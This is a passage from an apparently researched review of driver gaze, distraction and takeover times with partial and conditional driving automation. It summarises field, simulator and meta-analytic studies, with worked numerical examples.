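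Handovers are still frequent. AAA's *2025 Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) tested five cars in heavy traffic on Los Angeles highways. The hands-free systems prompted drivers to put their hands back on the wheel every 5.5 miles, or about every 15 minutes. These systems had a notable event, such as a poor response to a car cutting in, every 7.2 miles, compared with every 2.3 miles for systems that require hands on the wheel. The drivers were test staff looking for faults, so the results are weak evidence of how an ordinary commuter would watch the road.

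*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) has the largest recent collection of takeovers, with 16,446 by 364 drivers of many Level 2 cars. It includes video of the road but not of the driver's face. In takeovers that involved braking or steering, drivers started to act before the system disengaged 65.6% of the time. When they braked, the time to collision (how long the car would take to hit the one ahead at current speeds) was shortest on average about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. The Super Cruise drivers were looking at the instrument cluster more than usual in those seconds. In most of Wang and Zhou's takeovers, though, the driver had probably already seen the problem before taking over, so the shortest time to collision and the extra glances at the cluster may seldom occur in the same event.

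MIT researchers have also used their recordings to predict when control will pass between driver and car. Wu (2026) reports in *April Updates on AgeLab Driving Research* that Zhao and Gershon found measurable changes in drivers' behaviour, the car's movement and the driving context several seconds beforehand. Predicting when a takeover will happen could help a car prepare for it, but doesn't show whether drivers who look away take longer to resume control.

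Ford's BlueCruise, another hands-free Level 2 system with a camera, is now in 1.22 million vehicles, and its use rose 88% in 2025 (Mixon, 2026, *BlueCruise Usage Skyrockets 88% as F-150 Drivers Lead the Hands-Free Charge*). Field measurements of where its drivers look do not seem to have been published. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (NTSB, 2026), which covers two fatal crashes, reports that a brief glance at the road was enough to reset BlueCruise's distraction timer.

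In MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *NTSB Investigation into Fatal BlueCruise Crashes Highlights Opportunity for Human-Aware Technology* (2026), Gershon uses the term "check behaviors" for glances in which a driver looks up just long enough to avoid a warning and then goes back to the phone. These glances would raise percent road center (PRC) without making the driver much more aware of the traffic. The Super Cruise drivers do not seem to have done this much, because half of their glances at the road before the request lasted about 2 seconds or more. Owners may do it more, since they have years to learn how the camera works and these drivers had only a month.

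## Level 2 switched on against Level 2 switched off

The MIT recordings of Autopilot and Super Cruise drivers centre on the moment when automation ends, which may not resemble the long stretches of driving in between. Other researchers sample ordinary driving from video of cars with Level 2 systems. They count glances in clips where the system is on and in clips where the driver could have used it but drove by hand.

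### What matching removes and what it leaves

In the best version of this design, both sets of clips come from the same drivers in the same cars. As in the MIT comparison of Autopilot drivers with themselves, this rules out differences between people. It also rules out differences between cars, such as where the touchscreen is. Researchers can match the clips on conditions such as time of day. Using only manual clips in which the system was available also helps, because it leaves out streets where Level 2 does not work and drivers have to watch the road anyway.

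Even in matched comparisons, drivers choose when to switch Level 2 on. They may do so because the road is empty, they are tired, or they want to answer a message. In the last case, the message is the reason for both switching the system on and looking at the phone, and the driver might have looked at the phone just as much in a car without Level 2.

In *Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions*, Stapel, Happee and colleagues (2022) could check how much this choice matters because their drivers spent the first month steering by hand. They lent cars to people in the Netherlands who were new to Level 2 and, after that month, let them use the automation as they liked for two months. Ten drivers produced usable records, three in a Tesla Model S and seven in a BMW 540i.

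On highways, these drivers used cruise control and lane keeping together 63% of the time in the Tesla and 57% in the BMW. On roads with a limit below 70 km/h they did so less than 8% of the time, and they preferred to drive by hand on the links between highways. Manual driving also fell from 40% of highway time to 27.5% after the first half hour of a trip. Manual and automated clips from the same driver on the same trip can therefore differ in the type of road and in how tired the driver is.

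Stapel and colleagues could not track gaze reliably. Their software inferred the area of the driver's attention from head position and was right only 69% of the time, so they instead measured how widely drivers turned their heads from side to side on highways. In the Tesla, the standard deviation of head angle was 13.5 degrees in the manual month and 15.7 degrees in manual driving once automation was available. In the BMW, it rose from 9.5 to 10.2 degrees.

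Driving with both functions on reduced head movement compared with later manual driving, but made no difference compared with the first month. The researchers suggest that drivers kept the manual mode for situations that need more looking around, such as lane changes. The study had only ten drivers and used a crude measure, so it cannot establish the size of this effect. But the effect applies to every study that uses "available but unused" clips, because drivers have already handed the easy parts over to automation. The remaining driving probably has more mirror checks, which would hide some of automation's effect if mirrors count as off-road, and fewer glances at phones, which would exaggerate the effect on non-driving tasks.

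### Three studies from Virginia Tech

The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute ran a large study of this kind for NHTSA, *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* (Russell, Blanco and colleagues, 2018). The institute lent ten instrumented cars to 120 drivers for four weeks each. The cars were mid-2010s versions of the Audi Q7, Infiniti Q50, Mercedes E350, Tesla Model S and Volvo XC90. The drivers covered 216,585 miles, 70,384 of them with both automated steering and speed control on.

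The researchers found no link between using the automation and doing non-driving tasks. According to Stapel and colleagues' summary of the results, drivers were doing such tasks about 60% of the time whether or not the system was on, and they spent a similar share of time with their eyes off the road, in glances of similar length. Drivers responded to requests to hold the wheel about as fast in the last week as in the first, although some deliberately ignored a few requests in the first week to see what the car would do. A smaller sample of longer highway drives gave similar results.

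Russell and colleagues recorded 5 minor crashes, none with injury or visible damage, and 66 near-crashes, or one event every 3,050 miles. The event rate had no statistical relationship with whether the automation was on, and none of the events came with a takeover request. This is reassuring only about large effects. If automation made no difference, about 23 of the 71 events would fall in the miles with both functions on, but chance alone could produce anywhere from about 15 to 31. The event rate would have had to be roughly 60% higher with automation to be distinguishable from chance. Drivers also tend to use Level 2 on easier roads, where fewer events should occur, so an equal rate could hide some added risk.

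Two later studies from the same institute did find a difference in gaze. Noble, Miles and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating driver eye glance behavior and secondary task engagement*, compared 148 stretches of driving by 19 people from a naturalistic study that recorded drivers for up to a year. With automation active, the drivers spent more time looking away from the road, looked away more often, and their longest glance away lasted longer. They were also more likely to browse on a phone, but no more likely to do non-driving tasks in general.

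The average length of an off-road glance did not change in Noble's study. The longest glance did get longer, but this may be only because drivers looked away more often, which gave them more chances to take a long one. If 4% of glances last over 2 seconds, a driver who makes 10 glances has a 34% chance of at least one that long, and a driver who makes 15 has a 46% chance.

Anderson, Glaser and Klauer (2024, *Evaluation of Eyes Off Road During L2 Activation on Uncontrolled Access Roadways*) studied roads with junctions, where cars can turn and cross, making Level 2 harder to supervise than on a motorway. Klauer and Anderson (2023) published the dataset under the same title. It contains 771 events with 30 seconds of glances each, or about six and a half hours of driving. The researchers matched events with Level 2 on to events with it available but off, using time of day and other criteria.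 They also distinguished between driving with no intersection, going straight through one, and turning.

The study counted off-road glances in two ways. The first count included every glance away from the road ahead. The second left out driving-related glances, such as a look to the left for crossing traffic. The difference matters at junctions, where a driver who stares straight ahead is driving badly.

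With Level 2 on, drivers looked away more often and for longer in total, and both their average and longest glances away were longer. The type of intersection affected some of these measures and sometimes changed the effect of the automation. Drivers also looked away more below 37 mph (60 km/h) and took their hands off the wheel more with the system on. Looking away at low speed makes some sense, because a car covers 33 metres in 2 seconds at 60 km/h, compared with 61 metres at 110 km/h. But slow roads with junctions have more hazards that appear at close range, so the lower speed may protect drivers less than they think.

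### Glances at the touchscreen

Virginia Tech's coders worked from video, which limits how much driving they can cover. The touchscreen study *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* had far more data because a camera in the instrument cluster tracked gaze automatically. It covers 10,139 sequences of touchscreen use in more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test cars between October 2021 and January 2022. Of these, 8,655 were in manual driving, 770 with cruise control alone and 714 with both cruise control and lane centring.

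Cruise control alone accounted for much of the change. Compared with manual driving, average glances at the screen were 12% longer with cruise control and 20% longer with both functions. The odds of a glance over 2 seconds were 2.7 times as high with cruise control and 3.6 times as high with both. These odds ratios make the increase in probability look larger than it was, because such glances were already common. The model's coefficients imply that, on a typical trip, a sequence included at least one such glance about 28% of the time in manual driving, 52% with cruise control and 59% with both.

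Glances may lengthen partly because drivers save harder tasks for automated driving. With both functions on, the odds that drivers touched a map were 2.3 times as high as in manual driving, while their use of ordinary buttons hardly changed. Maps and lists take more looking, so glances could lengthen overall even if drivers looked at each kind of control the same way in both modes.

To rule out other explanations, the researchers excluded sequences with a passenger in the car, who might have been the one touching the screen, and sequences in which the automation changed state partway through. But privacy rules prevented them from telling drivers apart, so they could not compare the same driver's glances with automation on and off. The drivers were also Mercedes-Benz employees licensed to drive prototypes, who know the systems better than most customers. The study is strong evidence that screen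 glances are longer with automation on, but weaker evidence that automation makes an individual driver's glances longer.

### The pooled result and why studies disagree

Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants in a meta-analysis. Seventeen samples, 6 on real roads and 11 in simulators, had usable data on gaze. The researchers converted each result to a standardised mean change, which is the difference between manual and Level 2 driving divided by a standard deviation. This puts seconds, percentages and angles on one scale, where 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the table, a positive number means more looking away, or more non-driving tasks, with Level 2 on. (Vasta and Biondi use the opposite sign.)

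| Measure | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All gaze measures | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| More looking at instrument panels | 0.66 | 0.44 to 0.87 |
| More looking elsewhere off the road | 0.40 | 0.16 to 0.63 |
| Less looking at the road and mirrors | 0.62 | 0.16 to 1.08 |
| Non-driving tasks, simulators | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| Non-driving tasks, real roads | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |

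The shift in gaze is medium-sized, and the researchers found no sign that journals had left out null results on it, though they did find such signs for non-driving tasks. A standardised effect does not show how many seconds drivers look away, because it is measured in standard deviations. If PRC had a standard deviation of 8 points across the drivers in a study, an effect of 0.5 would mean a fall of 4 points.

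The studies' results differ by more than chance would explain. Vasta and Biondi test this with a statistic called Q, which was 114 for their 37 gaze results. It would be about 36 if every study were measuring the same effect. By the usual rough formula, (114 − 36) / 114, about two thirds of the variation reflects real differences between studies. That estimate is less precise than it looks because several results come from the same people, but the pooled 0.51 is clearly an average over situations in which automation matters a lot and others in which it hardly matters.

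Vasta and Biondi offer three explanations for the conflicting findings, one of which is drivers' experience with Level 2. Two studies compared people who were used to Level 2 with people who were not, and only the experienced drivers did more non-driving tasks with it on. In Dunn and colleagues (2021), whose results are in the meta-analysis, a sample of 30 drivers looked away more with Level 2 on, while a sample of 120 did not. The larger sample is probably the NHTSA study's drivers, who had only four weeks with their cars. A difference in experience would reconcile the 2018 null result with the later Virginia Tech findings, although Stapel and colleagues saw no steady change in head movement over drivers' first months with automation.

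A second explanation is boredom. Supervising a car that steers itself demands little, so drivers may look for something else to do, and the effect would depend on the road and the length of the drive. In a simulator study by Miller and Boyle (2019), off-road glances lengthened during a 40-minute drive with automation but not in manual driving. The meta-analysis gives this explanation only limited support. Vasta and Biondi found no overall difference in mental workload between manual and Level 2 driving (0.04, confidence interval −0.08 to 0.15), and drivers have less reason to be bored if automation does not make driving less demanding.

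Drivers' behaviour may depend on whether they choose to use the system. Cooper and colleagues (2023) followed 30 people for six to eight weeks and found that they did fewer non-driving tasks when free to choose whether Level 2 was on than when told to drive with it on or off. Experiments that tell people to use automation may therefore show more non-driving tasks than occur in everyday driving.

Differences in measurement probably add to the disagreement. Vasta and Biondi treat greater gaze dispersion as looking away, but checking mirrors and side roads also spreads a driver's gaze. They also count looks at the instrument panel as looking away, although drivers check it to see whether the automation is on. The extra looks elsewhere are more worrying, but their pooled effect is smaller.

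### Drivers time their glances to the traffic

All these comparisons measure how much drivers look away, but a crash usually requires looking away at the wrong moment. Morando, Victor and Dozza (2016), in *Drivers anticipate lead-vehicle conflicts during automated longitudinal control*, examined those moments in a European field test of cruise control. The drivers were Volvo employees in their own V70 and XC70 cars from 2009 and 2010. The system was Level 1, so the drivers still steered.

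Cruise control can usually brake at no more than about 0.3 g, so the cars also had a collision warning for when the car ahead slows more sharply. The researchers found 125 warnings, involving 43 drivers, and coded gaze frame by frame for the 10 seconds before and after each one. Of these, 87 came during a real conflict with a car ahead. The other 38 were false alarms with no threat on the road, which makes them a useful control group.

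| Moment | Eyes on the road, real conflict | Eyes on the road, false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Steady driving beforehand | about 78% | about 78% |
| 2 s before the warning | 81% | about 78% |
| At the warning | 95% | 83% |
| 0.5 s after | 98% | 97% |
| Lowest point in the next 7 s | 62% | 64% |

In real conflicts, most drivers who had been looking away looked back at the road before the warning sounded. The share of drivers watching the road did not rise before false alarms, so the drivers in real conflicts must have been responding to something in the developing conflict. Morando and colleagues identify three likely cues: the feel of their own car slowing, the brake lights ahead, and the growing image of the car in front.

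Drivers probably felt their car slowing before they could see that they were closing on the car ahead. They began to look up as cruise control slowed the car by about 0.2 m/s², which is roughly the smallest deceleration people can feel, and they can feel it wherever they are looking. As the gap closes, the image of the car ahead grows. A car of width W at distance R fills an angle of 2 × arctan(W / 2R), and if the gap closes at speed v, the angle grows at 4Wv / (4R² + W²). People looking straight ahead notice the growth at around 0.0036 radians per second, which a car 1.8 metres wide and 30 metres ahead reaches when the gap closes at about 1.8 m/s. The threshold is nearly twice as high for someone looking slightly away, and in these conflicts they would have noticed the growth about a second after they could feel the slowing.

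Time spent looking off the road can overstate risk. Drivers were looking away about 22% of the time in steady driving but in only 5% of cases when the warning came, so the steady-driving average overstates the chance of looking away at a warning by a factor of more than four. About four fifths of the off-road glances around real conflicts were also driving-related, such as looks at the instrument cluster or mirrors. Cruise control makes conflicts less frequent by keeping a safe gap.

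Morando (2019) concludes in his thesis, *Drivers' response to attentional demand in automated driving*, that gaze has to be judged against the driving situation, and that current systems may not reduce drivers' ability to react to hazards. Measurements from cars that also steered partly support him. Morando, Victor and Dozza (2019), in *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation*, tracked drivers' eyes in ten 2014 Volvo V60s with cruise control and a lane keeping aid. They found that gaze depended on the automation, on whether there was a car ahead and on whether it was light. According to Stapel and colleagues, automation lowered median percent road centre (PRC) by about 3 points in these data, while following another car raised it by about 4.

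In the same cars, Morando and colleagues also found 1,770 sequences in which drivers switched back and forth between the road and something else. Each had at least three off-road glances and no look at the road longer than 3 seconds. PRC was 48% in these sequences with automation and 49% without, compared with 80% in routine driving. The typical off-road glance lasted 0.85 seconds with automation and 0.83 without. Automation may change how often people start such sequences more than how they look around within them. However, only two of the 16 drivers appear in both groups, so habits common among the drivers in one group could hide an effect.

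### Hazards that give no early cue

The false alarms also show the limit of this defence, because no cue came before them to draw drivers' eyes back to the road. About 17% of drivers were looking away when the warning sounded. Within half a second nearly all of them were looking at the road, so the warning worked, but a silent failure would give no warning. For a hazard that starts without any cue, the average share of time drivers spend looking off the road is a fair estimate of the chance that a driver is looking away.

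Suppose that one conflict in five gives no early cue, and that drivers are looking away in 20% of those conflicts and 5% of the rest. They would then be looking away in 8% of all conflicts, and half of those cases would come from conflicts with no early cue. Making cued conflicts safer would not help with that half. None of these studies measured how many conflicts with Level 2 on give no early cue, so the actual split is unknown.

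The most useful cue, the driver's own car slowing down, depends on the automation detecting the hazard. If cruise control fails to react to a stopped car, the driver feels no braking and can only see the stopped car's image growing. By the same formula, a driver approaching a stopped car at 110 km/h while watching the road could notice this growth at about 124 metres, or 4 seconds before impact. With the eyes slightly off the road, the distance drops to about 94 metres, or 3 seconds. The threshold keeps rising as the eyes move further from the road, so someone looking at a phone in their lap would have even less time.

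Simulator studies have produced conflicting results on whether drivers with automation anticipate conflicts as well as manual drivers do. He, DeGuzman and Donmez cite an experiment by Merat and Jamson (2009) in which drivers of automated cars braked later than manual drivers when a car ahead slowed critically. The experimenters interpreted this as poorer anticipation. But Vasta and Biondi review one study in which drivers using Level 2 looked longer than manual drivers at cues to an upcoming event, and another that found no difference in how people looked for hazards.

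Morando's best evidence also comes from drivers who were still steering. They had to look at the road every few seconds to stay in their lane, whatever the traffic was doing. A Level 2 driver does not have to, and if the lane centring lets the car drift, there may be no brake lights, no slowing and no vehicle growing larger ahead to draw the driver's eyes back to the road.

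## Handing back control on a public road in Gothenburg

In all the field studies so far, drivers had to watch the road. At Level 3 they may read or watch a film until the car prompts them to take over, so the main concern is how quickly they can take in the road again. Pipkorn and colleagues studied this in real traffic in Gothenburg, Sweden, using a car that only seemed to drive itself.

### A hidden driver in the back seat

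The car was a Volvo XC90 with a second steering wheel and set of pedals in the middle of the back seat, where participants could not see them. When a participant switched on the "automation", a person in the back took over the driving, a method called Wizard of Oz. Participants could see this person's head and shoulders, and the researchers told them the person was supervising the automation and would step in if needed.

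Thirty employees of Volvo Cars took part. None was a test driver or worked directly on automated driving, but 83% regularly used adaptive cruise control. Each first drove two baseline laps of a 30 km route, alone and by hand. The speed limit was 70 or 80 km/h. They then drove two more laps with a test leader in the car, by hand except for four automated stretches of four to six minutes each. The researchers told participants that they were not responsible for the driving during these stretches and could use a phone or magazine, but would have to respond to takeover requests.

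Every stretch of automated driving ended with a request to take over, as it would if the car were nearing an exit it could not handle. The car played a tone and showed the message "Autopilot ending" in the instrument cluster, where a red bar shrank over the 6 seconds the driver had to respond. To take over, the driver held down two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 seconds while two more bars in the cluster moved together.

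Pipkorn and colleagues describe the simulated system as "generally equivalent to SAE Level 4". A Level 4 car must reach safety by itself if nobody responds to a request to take over, while a Level 3 car need not. But the participants' role was close to that of a Level 3 driver, because they could look away for as long as they liked and were expected to take over within seconds when asked. The results are therefore relevant to Level 3, although people may look away more freely if they believe the car could manage without them.

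### Where drivers looked before the request

Coders labelled gaze from 30 seconds before each request to 30 seconds after it, which gave 112 usable handovers. Median PRC was 41% in the 30 seconds before the request, compared with 75% in manual driving. Drivers directed most of their off-road gaze at items such as phones, followed by the centre screen and a tablet mounted above it.

Off-road glances also became much longer with the automation on. In manual driving, 98% lasted 2 seconds or less, and the longest lasted 3.6 seconds. With the automation on, 62% did, 7% lasted more than 20 seconds, and the longest lasted about 5 minutes, almost a whole automated stretch.

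Out of 100 off-road glances, the 7 longest would add up to at least 140 seconds, while the 62 short ones would add up to at most 124. The 7% figure probably overstates how common such long glances were over the whole drive, because the researchers counted the full length of any glance that overlapped the 30-second window. Such a window is about three times as likely to catch part of a one-minute glance as part of a one-second glance.

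The drivers also differed widely. Some watched the road for most of the time and others hardly looked at it, so the median describes few of them well. The table gives median PRC for each of the four requests:

| Request | 30 s before | First 6 s after | 15 to 30 s after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57% | 37% | 71% |
| Second | 25% | 35% | 73% |
| Third | 28% | 35% | 69% |
| Fourth | 34% | 37% | 73% |

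The differences between requests were not statistically significant (p = 0.25), and the standard deviations in that column are between 31 and 38 points, so the fall from 57% to 25% after the first request is weak evidence of growing trust. With 27 drivers per request, though, the study could easily have missed a real change. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a simulator study in which people who used a motorway system in six sessions on different days came to trust it more and watched the road less.

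In an earlier simulator experiment at the University of Leeds, Jamson, Merat and colleagues (2013), in *Behavioural changes in drivers experiencing highly-automated vehicle control in varying traffic conditions*, gave 49 drivers a choice of films, magazines and games. PRC fell less than in Gothenburg, from 74.5% in manual driving to 54% with automation. Automated drivers looked at the road more in heavy traffic than in light traffic, while traffic made no difference to manual drivers. The Leeds team counted only fixations within a 6-degree circle around the driver's most frequent gaze point, so their 54% is not directly comparable with Gothenburg's 41%. It is still odd that people looked away so much on a real road, where a mistake could hurt them. Pipkorn and colleagues suspect that having a person in the back seat made participants feel safer, which may be part of the explanation.

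### Where drivers looked after the request

When the request came, 37% of drivers' gaze was on the road. One second later, only 8% was. Even if no one had looked up at the road in that second, the request had drawn away the eyes of more than three quarters of the drivers who had been watching it.

Most of this gaze went to the instrument cluster, as it did when Super Cruise handed back control. In 75% of the handovers, drivers looked at the cluster at least twice within 6 seconds. This was largely because the message, the countdown and the bars that confirmed the button press were all in the cluster, so another design might produce fewer glances. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest showing the message in a head-up display, which projects it into the driver's view of the road, but they warn that a driver could look towards the road and still attend only to the message.

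In the first 6 seconds after the request, median PRC was 34%, so a typical driver looked at the road for about 2 of the 6 seconds. Between 6 and 15 seconds, drivers gradually shifted their gaze from the cluster to the road. From 15 seconds on, median PRC was 71.3%, almost the same as the 71.4% in a matching 15-second stretch of manual driving.

The 15-second recovery time is approximate, and Pipkorn and colleagues give 15 to 30 seconds in their conclusion. They chose the boundaries between the later intervals by looking at a plot of the same data. It is also a group result, so some drivers will have recovered sooner and others later.

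The statistical test behind the recovery also appears to contain an error. The paper reports z = −2.67 with p = 0.79, but that z corresponds to p = 0.008, which would mean that gaze had not fully recovered. The z value more likely has a misplaced decimal point, since −0.267 would give the reported p and the two medians are almost identical.

### Having control without knowing the traffic

A driver can press two buttons without knowing anything about the road, but driving safely afterwards requires knowing how far away the car ahead is, whether the gap is closing and whether anyone is in the next lane. One look ahead is enough to see that there is a car, but judging its speed takes longer, and checking the next lane takes a separate look in the mirror. A manual driver who looks back at the road after a one-second glance away has a recent picture of the traffic to update, while someone who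 has been reading for three minutes has to build that picture from the beginning.

Takeover time does not measure this. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an average takeover time of 2.7 seconds across 129 studies and a typical time budget of 7 seconds. In Gothenburg, drivers were still looking at the road less than usual at both times, so the difference of more than 4 seconds does not show that drivers have time to spare. At 80 km/h, a driver who took over at 2.7 seconds would then travel about 270 metres before the 15-second mark, fully responsible for the car and still watching the road less than in ordinary driving.

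Timing only the first look at the road also overstates how quickly drivers return their attention to it. That look came within about 2 to 3 seconds in earlier simulator and test-track studies, but the Gothenburg drivers often looked away again several times afterwards.

Some of the glances away from the road may be harmless, since mirror checks lower PRC here too. Low PRC in the first 6 seconds is more worrying, because drivers spent so much of that time looking at the instrument cluster.

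### Handovers triggered by looking away

Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, analysed data from 37 people who drove on a motorway in the Leeds simulator. In one drive the automation switched off every 6 minutes. In another it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road centre for 10 seconds or more. In both drives it came back on after about a minute of manual driving. By the third switch-off, about half of the drivers had learned to keep the automation on by facing the road.

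According to Pipkorn and colleagues' account of these results, PRC at handover was about 70% after the regular switch-offs and 58% after those triggered by a long off-road glance. In the long-glance group, it reached 80% after 15 to 20 seconds. The Gothenburg drivers, many of whom had also been looking at something else, recovered in a similar time. The regular group needed less recovery because these drivers were supposed to keep watching the road even with the automation on.

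Over the whole first minute, PRC was nearly the same after both kinds of handover (73% and 72%). After regular switch-offs it stayed fairly steady, but after triggered ones it rose sharply at 15 to 20 seconds and then drifted down until about 40 to 45 seconds. Drivers' steering took 35 to 40 seconds to settle after both kinds. The Gothenburg study coded gaze only until 30 seconds after the request, so it could not have detected a later dip in gaze toward the road.

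This is weaker evidence about the effect of gaze than it may appear. A handover triggered by looking away starts with low PRC almost by definition. The regular handovers were predictable, and Merat and colleagues attribute the better performance after them to drivers expecting the change. Because gaze and predictability varied together, the study cannot separate their effects. The comparison also depended on which drivers happened to look away, and people who look away for 10 seconds may drive differently in other respects.

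In an earlier experiment in the same simulator, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2012) had 50 people drive both manually and with automation. On some stretches, the drivers also played a spoken guessing game, which took their minds off the road but not necessarily their eyes. As described in *Highly Automated Driving, Secondary Task Performance, and Driver State*, a roadside sign warned them about 1,500 metres before an obstruction in their lane, which gave them roughly 48 seconds at 70 mph (113 km/h) to take over and change lanes. The researchers recorded blinks but did not report PRC, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether gaze mattered.

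Without the game, 83% of manual drivers and 81% of automated drivers changed lanes between the sign and the first traffic cone. With the game, manual drivers slowed down more as they approached the obstruction, and automated drivers did not. Merat and colleagues conclude that performance was worst when distracted drivers had to take back control, but more automated drivers (71%) than manual drivers (64%) changed lanes in time while playing the game. At most, the experiment suggests that drivers who are watching the road may still respond less fully when thinking about something else.

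### What the Gothenburg drives could not test

Volvo employees may trust a Volvo more than other people would, and they may know more about driver assistance. The test leader and the person in the back seat could have changed how participants behaved, and neither was in the car for the manual baseline. All the handovers took place on one day, so the study cannot show whether drivers eventually learn to recognise the tone and stop looking at the cluster.

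Pipkorn and colleagues call for naturalistic data from a wider population, but there are few cars to collect it from. In early 2026 the only models offering Level 3 were the BMW 7 Series and the Mercedes S-Class and EQS, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*, and both makers were dropping Level 3 from their revised cars. No new Level 3 car therefore appears to be on sale in Europe or the United States in December 2026, and it is unclear whether anyone has published gaze recordings from owners of the older cars.

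The handovers were also planned, with no sudden braking and nothing blocking the lane, so the study cannot show whether a driver looking at the cluster would have crashed. Drivers might have looked up sooner if the traffic had changed, as Morando's cruise-control drivers did when their own car began to slow. Or they might have missed the change because they were busy with the display and the buttons for the first few seconds. Pipkorn and colleagues did not relate gaze before the request to how quickly or how well each driver took over, so the Gothenburg data do not show whether drivers who had looked away for minutes did worse than those who had kept watching. Answering that question requires an experiment with a hazard, which is why researchers have used simulators and, at Volvo, a test track.

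## Predicting takeover time from gaze in driving simulators

In a simulator, researchers can expose every driver to the same hazard at the same moment without risking injury if a driver responds too late. The automation is also simulated, so it has no model year, and it usually behaves like a Level 3 system.

### The steps of a takeover

After a takeover request, a driver who was looking away has to look back at the road, understand the situation, choose a response, return hands and feet to the controls, and steer or brake. Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015), in *What determines the take-over time?*, argue that some of these steps overlap. Drivers can move their hands and feet while still taking in the scene, because moving a limb and judging traffic draw on different mental resources. But they have to look at the road before they can understand the situation, and they have to understand it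 before they can choose a response.

Suppose a driver looks up 0.7 seconds after the takeover request and needs another 0.8 seconds to understand the scene and decide to steer. If the hands reach the wheel at 1.1 seconds, the driver steers at about 1.5 seconds. If a long spell of looking away adds half a second to understanding the scene, the driver steers at about 2 seconds. But if the driver also has to put down a tablet, which delays the hands until 2.5 seconds, the extra half second doesn't delay steering, because the driver still decides to steer before the hands reach the wheel.

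Under this model, drivers who look away from the road before the takeover request can be slower to look back, understand the situation and decide what to do. Looking away should not slow their hand and foot movements unless they were also holding the object they were looking at.

### What 129 studies say about eyes and hands

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 520 mean takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Only five studies used a real car. Most of the 129 gave drivers a takeover request, but some gave no request and measured takeover time from an event instead.

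The researchers analysed these data in three ways. First, they compared pairs of conditions within the same study, such as with and without a task. This gives the best evidence of cause because little else differs between the conditions. Second, they correlated the features of each experiment with its mean takeover time across all studies. This uses more data, but studies that differ in one feature usually differ in others too. Third, they fitted a mixed model to separate the effects of the features from one another and from differences between studies.

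The model predicts a takeover time of 2.15 seconds for its baseline case, an urgent Level 3 takeover (8 seconds or less to a crash) with an audible request, a visual task that leaves the hands free, and no other road users to consider.

| Feature | Difference within studies | Correlation across studies | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual task, hands free | +0.29 s | 0.13 | 1.95 s without, 2.15 s with |
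| Handheld device | +1.33 s | 0.30 | 2.15 s without, 2.71 s with |
| More time or less urgency | +1.35 s | 0.44 | 2.15 s at high urgency, 3.43 s at low |
| Other traffic to consider | +0.49 s | 0.08 | 2.15 s without, 2.58 s with |

A task that occupies only the eyes adds 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to takeover time, or 6 to 9 metres of travel at 110 km/h. Holding a device adds at least twice as much, which fits the idea that returning the hands to the wheel can be the slowest step. Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers not use handheld devices if a takeover could be urgent.

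The visual-task row is only indirect evidence about gaze, because it compares drivers with and without a task, and those with a task may still look up often. In the few studies that had drivers close their eyes beforehand, takeovers took 1.19 seconds longer than for alert drivers without a task. Closed eyes are an extreme case, but the result suggests that drivers who never look up from a visual task may be delayed by more than the small average for such tasks.

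Urgency had the most consistent effect on takeover time. Drivers take longer when they have more time, because they check the mirrors and adjust their seat before taking over. A driver who takes 4 seconds may therefore have been able to respond in 2.

With practice, drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over in an experiment, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people in several conditions. An owner whose car seldom asks for help may respond more like a participant facing a first request, so the pooled average probably underestimates takeover times in real use.

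### Why the slowest drivers matter most

In Zhang's meta-analysis, mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles on time budgets, repeats these figures. The longest mean is an outlier from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which the average driver took over with about 40 seconds left. No other mean exceeded 8.7 seconds.

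| Mean takeover time | Distance at 110 km/h |
|---|---|
| 0.69 s (shortest) | 21 m |
| 2.72 s (average) | 83 m |
| 8.7 s (upper limit without the countdown study) | 266 m |
| 19.79 s (countdown study) | 605 m |

Crash risk depends on individual drivers' takeover times, which these group averages don't show. Takeover times have a long right tail, meaning that a minority of drivers are much slower than the rest. Suppose two groups both average 2.7 seconds, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 1.4 seconds. If the times follow a lognormal curve, which has such a tail, about 1% of the first group and 7% of the second will not have responded after 5 seconds.

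Published mean takeover times also leave out some of the worst cases. Zhang and colleagues note that a study's average does not include participants who never reacted, and that a crash ends the trial, so no recorded time can exceed the time budget. They found that conditions with longer means also had larger spreads (r = 0.82), so the mean gives some indication of how long the slowest takeovers took. They still warn against using their results to estimate crash risk or set a safe time budget.

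Drivers also need time to complete the manoeuvre after they respond, so Liang and colleagues propose setting the time budget to the predicted takeover time plus a "takeover buffer". In the experiments they compared, recommended budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, and the buffer averaged 6.0 seconds, compared with 2.65 seconds for takeover time.

One experiment in their review found that drivers needed a buffer of at least 4 seconds to keep crashes below the researchers' limit. The commonly used 7-second budget would therefore leave 3 seconds to take over. In the example above, about 3 in 10 drivers in either group would miss that deadline, even though the average driver would meet it. But with a much longer budget, drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm.

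### Grouping drivers by how they watch the road

Zeeb and colleagues used gaze to predict takeover time. In Daimler's moving simulator, 89 people sat in a Mercedes E-Class cabin while a simulated system drove them along a motorway at 120 km/h behind an SUV. They wrote short texts and searched the internet on the centre screen with a rotary knob, which left their hands largely free.

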